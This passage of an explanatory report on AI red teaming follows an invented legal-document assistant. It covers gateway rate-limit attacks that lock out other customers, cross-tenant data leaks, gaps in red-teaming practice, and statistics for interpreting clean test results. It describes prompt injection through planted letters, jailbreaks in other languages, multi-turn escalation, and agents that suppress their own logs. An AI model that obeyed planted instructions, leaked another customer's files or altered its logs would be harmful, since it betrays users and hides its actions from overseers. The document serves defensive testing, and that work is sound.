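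The other way is to send requests that the gateway accepts. A gateway might allow each customer 15 requests a minute while a server accepts only six a minute from all customers combined. An attacker can then use up the server's limit while staying within their own. The server starts refusing requests, and the gateway puts that server into cooldown. In one run with a 15-second cooldown, the servers could answer again within three seconds of the attacker's last request, but the gateway was still rejecting the victim's requests after nine seconds.

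Short bursts can therefore cause long interruptions. In one 90-second test, the attacker was active about 1.5% of the time, yet 148 of the victim's 219 requests failed. Gao and colleagues didn't enforce individual allowances in that test, so a real attacker might not be able to sustain the attack.

The law firm may suffer more than a delay if it requires the provider to process its files in Europe. If the contractor puts every European server into cooldown, the gateway has to refuse the lawyers' questions or send them to another region. In the researchers' tests, the gateway broke such a rule in all 20 trials when it had a backup outside the permitted region, and refused all 20 requests when they switched the backup off.

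Disruption can even change a system's answer. The researchers built a system in which five voters answered multiple-choice questions and the most common answer won. The attacker controlled one voter and used rejected requests to stop the other four from voting. The attacker's answer then won on all eight questions where the group had originally chosen a different one.

Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. The gateway should ignore a customer's own over-limit requests when checking whether a server is healthy. It should also keep a separate cooldown for each customer when a server rejects requests because of a rate limit, and share cooldowns only for other faults. In five paired runs, the original gateway sent 54 of the victim's 60 requests to a backup after the main servers had recovered, while the gateway with separate cooldowns sent none.

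The second repair sends more requests to overloaded servers, because each customer now has to discover for itself that a server is full. With 64 customers sending requests at once, the median number of such requests rose from 15 to 209. In a test with 16 customers and healthy servers, the typical response time also rose, from about 19 to 25 milliseconds. Shortening everyone's cooldown restored the victim's service too, but it released the attacker just as quickly.

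The researchers used their own servers. When they wrote the paper, they had not yet told LiteLLM's maintainers about their findings. They reproduced the longer outage in Kong, another gateway, after turning on a health check that is off by default. Kong's regular tests of its servers ended that outage after about nine seconds.

A simple overload test on the document assistant could miss this fault. If the team floods the service from the contractor's account and measures the lawyers' waiting times only during the flood, it will see ordinary congestion. The team should keep sending the lawyers' questions after the flood stops and record which server and region answer each one. Testers should also try requests that the gateway is certain to refuse, since a refused request can still affect other customers.

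## What does red teaming leave untested?

A team that tested only the language model would miss most faults in caches, stored conversations and gateways. Critics of AI red teaming argue that most teams do roughly this and so leave whole kinds of failure untested.

### A hunt for flaws in models

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, and that in AI it has narrowed to searching for flaws in finished models. They want teams to ask what their own organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. A team that receives a finished chatbot and tries to provoke bad answers starts too late to address most of those questions.

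Of the two levels they propose, the micro level is a search for the limits of a model's abilities, unusual cases and risks before release. The macro level has seven stages, and the team asks different questions at each:

- **Inception:** Does the problem need AI at all, and what must the system never do?
- **Design:** How could the components interact badly, and how might people misuse the product or trust it too much?
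- **Data:** Whom do the data leave out, who could tamper with them, and what could someone learn by combining harmless-looking pieces?
- **Development:** Could an attacker get in through the tools and outside software that the engineers use?
- **Deployment:** What happens under real load, or when an update fails halfway?
- **Maintenance:** Would anyone notice a slow decline in quality, or have false alarms taught the staff to ignore warnings?
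- **Retirement:** What stays behind in backups, and which other systems still depend on the product?

The document assistant's provider chose at the design stage to keep every customer's files in one search index. A red team could have asked then what would happen if the filter failed, while separate indexes were still easy to adopt. Testers at the two levels should also share their findings. For example, if model testers find that the assistant obeys instructions planted in letters, the provider should reconsider whether to let it send email.

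Majumdar and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and don't count how many exercises tested only the model. They also concede that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI, and that teams still need better tools for macro-level work.

Microsoft is at least a partial exception to the criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers attacked a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. Their malicious file made the service send requests to internal systems it should not have contacted. The flaw had nothing to do with a language model, and engineers fixed it by updating the program and cutting it off from the network.

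### Developers test the harms they expect

A second criticism comes from a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry. CSET (2025) argues in its recommendations that a developer who organises a red-teaming exercise is predicting how its model might affect the world. That prediction influences who joins the team, which scenarios they try and what the developer does with the results.

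If a provider wrongly predicts its main risk, the mistake is hard to notice from the results of the exercise. For example, if the document assistant's provider expects offensive answers to be its main problem, its content-safety exercise may produce excellent results without revealing that the contractor could read the law firm's memo.

CSET recommends that developers include more than the model in the scope and release a product to a small group first to see how people use it. It also recommends testing a version without safeguards alongside the protected one. A team could compare the two by measuring how many characters or words an attacker has to change in a prompt to get past each one's defences.

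CSET also suggests replacing the list of things a model must not do with a short list of things it may do. This seems especially useful for isolation. If the assistant is allowed to answer only from files the user can open, any answer based on another company's file is a failure, even if nobody predicted that kind of leak.

### Languages and long conversations

Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that most testing is limited to English, but give no figure. Their claim is about how often teams skip other languages. For this or any other gap, a researcher could also measure how badly systems perform when someone does test the subject.

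A Microsoft team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the later stage of training, including safety training, only in English, yet the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give rates, and they say less common languages need further study.

Translation can also change what counts as a correct answer. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, the chatbot answered with the law of English-speaking countries. A team that tested only in Japanese would have missed this.

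The language of a question shouldn't affect the document assistant's search filter, which compares tenant labels. But if the filter fails, the model's refusal is the last barrier, and it could be weaker in Polish than in English. A red team that tests only in English might therefore see only refusals and miss that a site manager could get the memo by asking in Polish.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing single questions and long conversations separately, because a safety limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later. An attacker can make each request only slightly bolder than the one before. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that such methods work on a wide range of models, but again give no success rates.

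The average DEF CON conversation had about nine messages, too few to reveal a failure that first appears on the tenth turn. Long conversations also take more work to test, because a reviewer has to read each one in full to find where it went wrong. OWASP suggests giving each conversation an identifier and labelling every turn, which makes the failure easier to find.

### Tools and agents

Testing an agent means following a chain of actions, any of which could do harm before a person sees the result. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is devoted to this problem. According to a summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide covers 12 categories of threat, including hijacked permissions, false information planted in memory and actions that leave no trace.

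The summary also lists benchmarks for agents, including Agent Security Bench, in which attacks on 13 language models succeeded up to 84.3% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not describe current ones. But it suggests that a team testing only single replies at the time could have missed a serious weakness.

OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to confirm that an agent's controls work in normal use before attacking them. Otherwise they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. It also recommends sending forged tool requests straight to the software that grants access. If only a sentence in the model's instructions keeps the contractor out of the law firm's calendar, this test will reveal it.

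Testing only the model can miss a lot. OWASP gives the example of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. The attacks mostly exploited weak search permissions, so better safety training for the model would have done little to stop them.

### Harm that builds up across many users

Some failures become visible only across many answers. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of, for example, a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating a prompt can reveal a pattern that a single picture of a male boss cannot. The paper explains the method and prints sample images but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how large the bias is.

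Rare errors in the document assistant raise the same difficulty. If it left an important exception out of one contract summary in 200, a tester who read 50 summaries would have about a 78% chance of seeing no error (0.995⁵⁰). A firm whose employees request 300 summaries a day would receive, on average, one or two faulty ones a day.

Slower effects are even harder to test. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to consider how a product changes its users' behaviour and the work people do. For example, lawyers might gradually stop opening the original contracts because the summaries are usually right. A two-week exercise is too short to reveal that change, though the small early release that CSET suggests might.

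Attackers can also split their work into many small attempts, each too small to trigger an alarm. OWASP recommends testing whether a provider's monitoring detects this. For the document assistant, testers could send two suspicious questions a day from each of 30 user accounts at the contractor, instead of 60 from one account.

### Insiders

Majumdar and colleagues claim, citing research, that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks, but they give no figure. Overlooking these risks matters for shared services because a support engineer at the provider may be able to open any customer's files without fooling the model or breaking the search filter. A cross-tenant test starts from customers' accounts, so it doesn't test this kind of access.

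A team can imitate some of this access. OWASP AI Exchange suggests giving a tester direct access to the numbers that a search index stores for each passage, as if someone had stolen a backup, to see whether she can reconstruct the original text. It also recommends checking whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its own logs. The provider could also have a tester open the invented law firm's memo from a support engineer's account and check whether anyone questions the access.

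### Material that testers may not produce

Testers cannot legally create or possess some material, especially child sexual abuse imagery. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by the Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child exploitation, explains that teams test lawful substitutes instead. These are related content, behaviour and scenarios, which teams choose with help from lawyers and child-safety specialists.

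The coalition acknowledges that the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal. A safeguard may respond differently to a substitute than to the real thing, so a good result on the substitute is indirect evidence that the safeguard works. Unlike the other gaps, this one would remain even with a larger budget or a better scope.

A test can produce illegal material by accident, and companies have to report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another relevant authority. The coalition has created a reporting template that identifies such material as the result of a test. Without that information, investigators might look for a suspect or a victim who doesn't exist. In July 2026 the coalition was still asking policymakers for laws that allow clearly defined safety testing, which suggests that companies still see the law as an obstacle.

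### Do published guides include a second customer?

Some published guidance directly covers attacks between customers. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to log in as a user with few permissions and try to obtain another tenant's content, both by asking for it and through planted instructions. It also tells them to query the search index without the model, using different tenants' credentials. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the system fails the test even if the model does not use the passage.

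OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications covers the same danger. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition warns of attackers who infer information about other customers' documents even when login controls work. The article describes the risk but does not mention a test for it.

| Document | Attack from one customer on another | Closest related advice |
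|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange, security testing | Asks for a test, in its advice on document search | Query the index directly as different tenants |
| OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks, as reported by SC Media | Mentions the risk | Attackers may infer what other customers' documents contain |
| OWASP, generative AI guide | Silent in its main checklists | Test permissions on confidential documents, and leaks between separated AI components |
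| *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, summary | Silent, but covers a nearby risk | Test for leaks between sessions and between applications |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft | Silent | Attack whole systems, including databases and cloud resources |

This sample is small, and three of the five documents come from OWASP. It leaves out OpenAI's paper on external testing, all government guidance and a newer OWASP manual on red teaming. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, reported that it was open for public comment in July. The Cloud Security Alliance's full guide may be more specific than the summary. Microsoft's paper describes lessons from the company's work and was not meant as a checklist.

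The comparison shows how a conscientious team could fail to test isolation between customers, though it can't establish how common this omission is. A provider could work through the checklists in OWASP's generative AI guide with one invented company, test the permissions on every document, and never create a second tenant. OWASP AI Exchange would prevent that mistake for document search, but a team that ran only its retrieval exercise would still need separate tests for prompt caches and gateways.

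### How good are the replies to the critics?

Defenders of current practice are partly right that other people test isolation under another name. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance and the payment card rules both describe attacks between customers as penetration testing. OWASP AI Exchange likewise leaves conventional security testing to other resources, while advising teams to combine it with AI red teaming.

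The penetration testers and the AI testers can each assume that the other team has tested attacks on one customer through another customer's assistant. The penetration testers may never question the assistant, while the AI testers may question it thousands of times from a single account. FedRAMP's exemption for lower layers can create a similar gap between suppliers. The reply is convincing only if someone has compared the two teams' plans and confirmed that at least one includes these attacks.

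Companies don't publish everything they test. CSET considers this understandable, because details could reveal proprietary information or help attackers. Microsoft's paper contains only five case studies from more than 80 operations, so the fact that it doesn't mention tenants is very weak evidence that the company's team never tested isolation between them.

Unpublished tests don't help customers decide what to trust. There is also some evidence that private testing has missed problems or that providers have accepted them. In 2024, outside researchers reported that seven AI providers shared prompt caches between unrelated customers. Some of those providers may have known and considered the risk small, but their customers had no way to know that.

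Automation is a more practical solution. Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, its open-source red-teaming program, to rewrite prompts in different encodings, run known attack strategies and score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this lets them test much more than they could by hand, and that repeated attempts help them estimate how often a failure occurs.

Automation should help with the gaps in languages and long conversations, where the main obstacle is the amount of work. It helps much less with gaps that nobody has specified. A program can send 10,000 variations of a question from the contractor's account, but someone has to create the law firm's account and tell the program which answers count as leaks. OWASP notes that the common tools mostly test standalone models or web interfaces, and that people still have to check their scores. Technology Coalition adds that automated tests may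 be less effective at finding entirely new kinds of attack. Automation could even make the imbalance worse if managers judge a team by how many prompts it sends, since the team might then favour easy tests, as crowds favour easy harms.

The main reply to the criticism that red teaming leaves gaps is that no exercise was meant to be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the work of securing AI to continue indefinitely. They say the realistic goal is to repeat rounds of testing and repair until an attack costs more than the attacker would gain.

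That goal is sensible, and it supports testing isolation early, because the strategy memo could be very valuable to the contractor and he can exploit a broken search filter with one question. Gaps in an exercise also do less harm when later teams test what earlier ones left out. But if most teams start from the same threat models and tools, they will tend to leave out the same things, and more rounds won't correct that.

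### Making the gaps visible

OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to decide before testing which parts of the system they will cover, how deeply, and with how many test cases. Afterwards, they should list every category of threat they didn't test and treat each omission as a finding. An untested way of getting files into the system, for example, then appears in the report alongside the flaws the team found, and a manager has to decide what to do about it.

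For the document assistant, an invented coverage report might look like this:

| Area | What the team tried | What it left out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Search filter | 800 questions from each company's account, in English | Other languages, because no tester spoke them |
| Long conversations | 20 conversations of 15 turns | Conversations resumed after a week, for lack of time |
| Connected tools | The calendar, through the assistant and directly | Email, which engineers added after testing began |
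| Prompt cache | Nothing | All tests, because the model supplier forbids them |
| Provider's own staff | Nothing | All tests, because nobody had put insiders in the scope |

What the provider can do about an untested area depends on why it was left out. The provider can hire a Polish speaker or add insiders to the next exercise. It can't test the supplier's cache without permission, but it can ask for evidence from the supplier's own tests or choose another supplier.

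A single coverage percentage would be much less useful. "Search filter" could be one category or ten, depending on whether the team counts each file type separately, so a provider could raise its score by dividing up the areas it had tested. A count of failures is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (50%) mean something very different from 500 in 10 million (0.005%).

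A coverage report also can't list gaps that nobody has thought of. Incidents after release can reveal some of these, and the coalition recommends adding them to later rounds of testing. Majumdar and colleagues suggest sharing reports of flaws more widely through a central body that labels each report with the models and kinds of harm involved. The document assistant's provider could subscribe to reports about its language model and learn of a failure that another company found first.

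Publishing gaps in testing can hurt a provider commercially, because a provider that lists five untested areas may look worse than a competitor that lists none. Technology Coalition similarly warns that people who focus on the total number of failures may discourage thorough testing. Buyers could reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder to fill in the same table and treating any empty row as untested.

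## How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the provider's coverage report shows that the team sent 300 probes through the chat window and none caused a leak. One leak would have been enough to prove that the document assistant has a flaw, but the team can't rule out flaws however many attacks fail, because the next one might succeed. CSET warns that people often treat red-teaming results as a guarantee, when they are only "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

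A clean result can still rule out a high rate of failure, and the number of probes determines how high.

### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the chance that any one probe leaks, and assume for now that the probes are independent of each other. One probe stays clean with probability 1 − p, so all n stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

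(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean probes, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a leak. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean probes. A program sending 10,000 a night would need a month, and if the provider changed the product in that time, the count would have to start again.

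Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the team had divided its 300 probes equally among the chat window, the API and the download page, the limit for each route would be 3%.

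A provider that wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the equation with 0.01. The 99% limit is then about 4.6/n, or 1.5% for 300 probes.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The team would need about 3,000 clean probes to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. Even then, the contractor could have a better than even chance of getting part of the memo if the service let him send 1,000 questions. If it blocked him after ten suspicious ones, his chance would be about 1%.

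Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request affects whether a model produces harmful text. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, where the model always chose the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request with some randomness.

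| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could be false alarms from the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

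Running a prompt fewer times can also change the verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. A majority verdict would be too lenient for testing tenant isolation, though, because a question that leaked the memo once in 20 attempts would count as safe.

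### Where the arithmetic fails

The 3/n rule assumes independent probes, but a team's probes are often similar. The 300 clean probes might be 15 questions asked 20 times each. Repeating a question helps test the model, but a search filter will usually treat the same question the same way every time. The team has therefore run only 15 trials of the filter, and the upper limit is about 18%.

The limit also applies only to the mix of probes that the team sent. Real employees ask about other things and word their requests differently, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

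Attackers can learn from their failures. The site manager can read each refusal and change his next question, so his chance of success may rise with each attempt. A fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt in this way, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that had looked strong against fixed ones.

Finally, the checker may miss some leaks. If it catches 80% of them, the team sees leaks at a rate of only 0.8p. The limit then becomes:

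p ≈ 3/(0.8 × n) = 3.75/n

If the checker catches only 80% of leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate after 300 clean probes is about 1.25% instead of 1%. The team can estimate the checker's detection rate by adding known leaks to the answers and counting how many it finds.

This correction works only if the checker misses leaks at random. If a program searches only for canary codes and nobody reads the answers, 300 clean results provide no evidence about paraphrased leaks.

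### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a provider how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possible failure rates, an acceptable one (p₀) and a higher, worrying one (p₁). A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by:

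Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, the worrying failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. A clean result then multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by Λ, which is about 0.07, so that rate becomes much less plausible. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the odds change very little. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of that. Kaur argues that for failures this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

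A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failed attempt would be no evidence either way.

The value of a clean result therefore depends on which fault the team is looking for. When Arceo and Narsing switched their search filter off, nearly all of their cross-tenant probes leaked, so a clean run of those probes is excellent evidence that the filter is on. But if none of the probes covered scanned files, the run provides no evidence about scanned files that lack a tenant label.

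Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying failure rate of 1%, the clean result is about 1.4 times as strong. This is consistent with the asymmetry between leaks and clean results, because Kaur's comparison is about how often a system fails. For tenant isolation, testers first need to know whether one customer can reach another's data at all, and one reproducible leak is enough to show that this is possible.

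### What can be inspected and what can only be sampled

The search filter compares tenant labels by a fixed rule, so an engineer can list the situations the rule has to handle and test each one. Arceo and Narsing tested their access policy on 48 cases and got the right decision every time. If the cases were a random sample, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 6%. But if they cover every combination that the rule treats differently, they show that the rule itself is correct. The engineer can rerun the same cases after every change.

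Testers can't prove that a language model will never repeat a memo in its input, because the model has no readable rule for when it will do so and nobody can list every possible question. They can only sample its answers, and their results may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

Tenant isolation depends on both kinds of component, and on some that fall in between:

| Part of tenant isolation | How the team can check it | What it could still miss |
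|---|---|---|
| Search filter, download permissions, ownership of saved conversations, tenant salt in the prompt cache | Read the rule and test every relevant combination of user and owner | Data with the wrong label, a route that skips the rule, or a server running an old version |
| Delivery of replies when many requests arrive at once; protection against one customer slowing another | Read the code and sample the system's behaviour under heavy load | Faults that need an unusual sequence of events |
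| The model's refusal to repeat another tenant's text, or to follow an instruction in a letter | Sample its answers | Wordings and situations that nobody tried |

The middle row includes faults like the one that caused ChatGPT's 2023 leak. The provider should rely on components in the first row wherever it can, because the team can check their rules exactly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

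Some safe answers come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model gives an unwanted answer, even if it never did so in the test. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

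log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a deployment with n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

One test of this method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and they occurred 34% of the time across a wider range of test sizes.

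Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, assumed attackers who don't adapt, and studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have required a lot of sampling.

Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to make that estimate. They shift the model's internal values to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample k answers from it and correct for the change:

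estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives less weight to answers that the original model would rarely produce. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

They also used such estimates to accurately predict the worst results on prompts they had held back. But they had split the reworded requests at random, so most of the held-back prompts were probably rewordings of requests already in the test, and a new kind of attack would be much harder to predict.

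*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast based on test results can badly underestimate the worst case in deployment when the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The forecast then comes from a line fitted only to the milder prompts. The same problem appeared with real user prompts marked as toxic, where the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

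One solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the forecast's average squared error about 60-fold in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it 3.2-fold. The models trained this way had at most 8 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on the largest ones.

The document assistant's provider could use these forecasts to study how often the model reveals text it should keep secret. But a provider that rents its model may not have the weights or output probabilities needed for the methods that use less compute. The forecasts also won't help much with access checks, which usually fail without warning. For example, a faulty filter could block every probe in the test and then let through the first question about a scanned file.

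### Why success rates are seldom comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two products by their attack success rates makes sense only if both rates measure the same thing and both are accurate. Published studies often fail to meet one or both conditions.

One study reported that its attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival method. But the 89% came from generating 392 answers per request and picking the most promising, while the 31% came from one answer per request. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

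Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model each request from another study 50 times, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

The same ambiguity could affect a test of the document assistant. In the invented example, 12 of the 800 chat probes produced a leak, a rate of 1.5%. But those leaks came from four of the 40 questions, so 10% of the questions produced at least one leak. Both figures are correct, and a provider could choose to report only the lower one.

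The choice of prompts can also distort a rate. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A system that answered the other nine might look unsafe without having done anything wrong.

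Judges make mistakes too. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × α) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − α))

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

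These objections don't apply to a red team that only wants to find examples of failure. A leaked memo is a useful finding even if nobody can calculate how often it would leak.

### What a report has to state

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report includes:

- the version tested, the dates, and which safeguards were on
- which account attacked which, by what route, and what counted as a leak
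- the number of different probes and of repeats, for each route and direction
- how the team chose the probes, and whether testers could adapt them after a failure
- whether the same probes leaked when the team deliberately switched off the protection
- what share of known leaks the checker caught, including paraphrases
- the upper limit for each route, with its confidence level and assumptions
- which access rules an engineer inspected, and which results came only from sampling
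- what the team did not test, and which changes to the product would require a new test

For the document assistant, the provider might report that testers sent 300 different questions from the contractor's account to the March release, once each and only through the chat window. No law firm data appeared in the answers, although 290 of the same questions produced leaks on a copy with the search filter off. The checker caught 80% of planted leaks. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate for questions like these is therefore about 1.25%. The result doesn't cover uploaded letters, the API or any later release.
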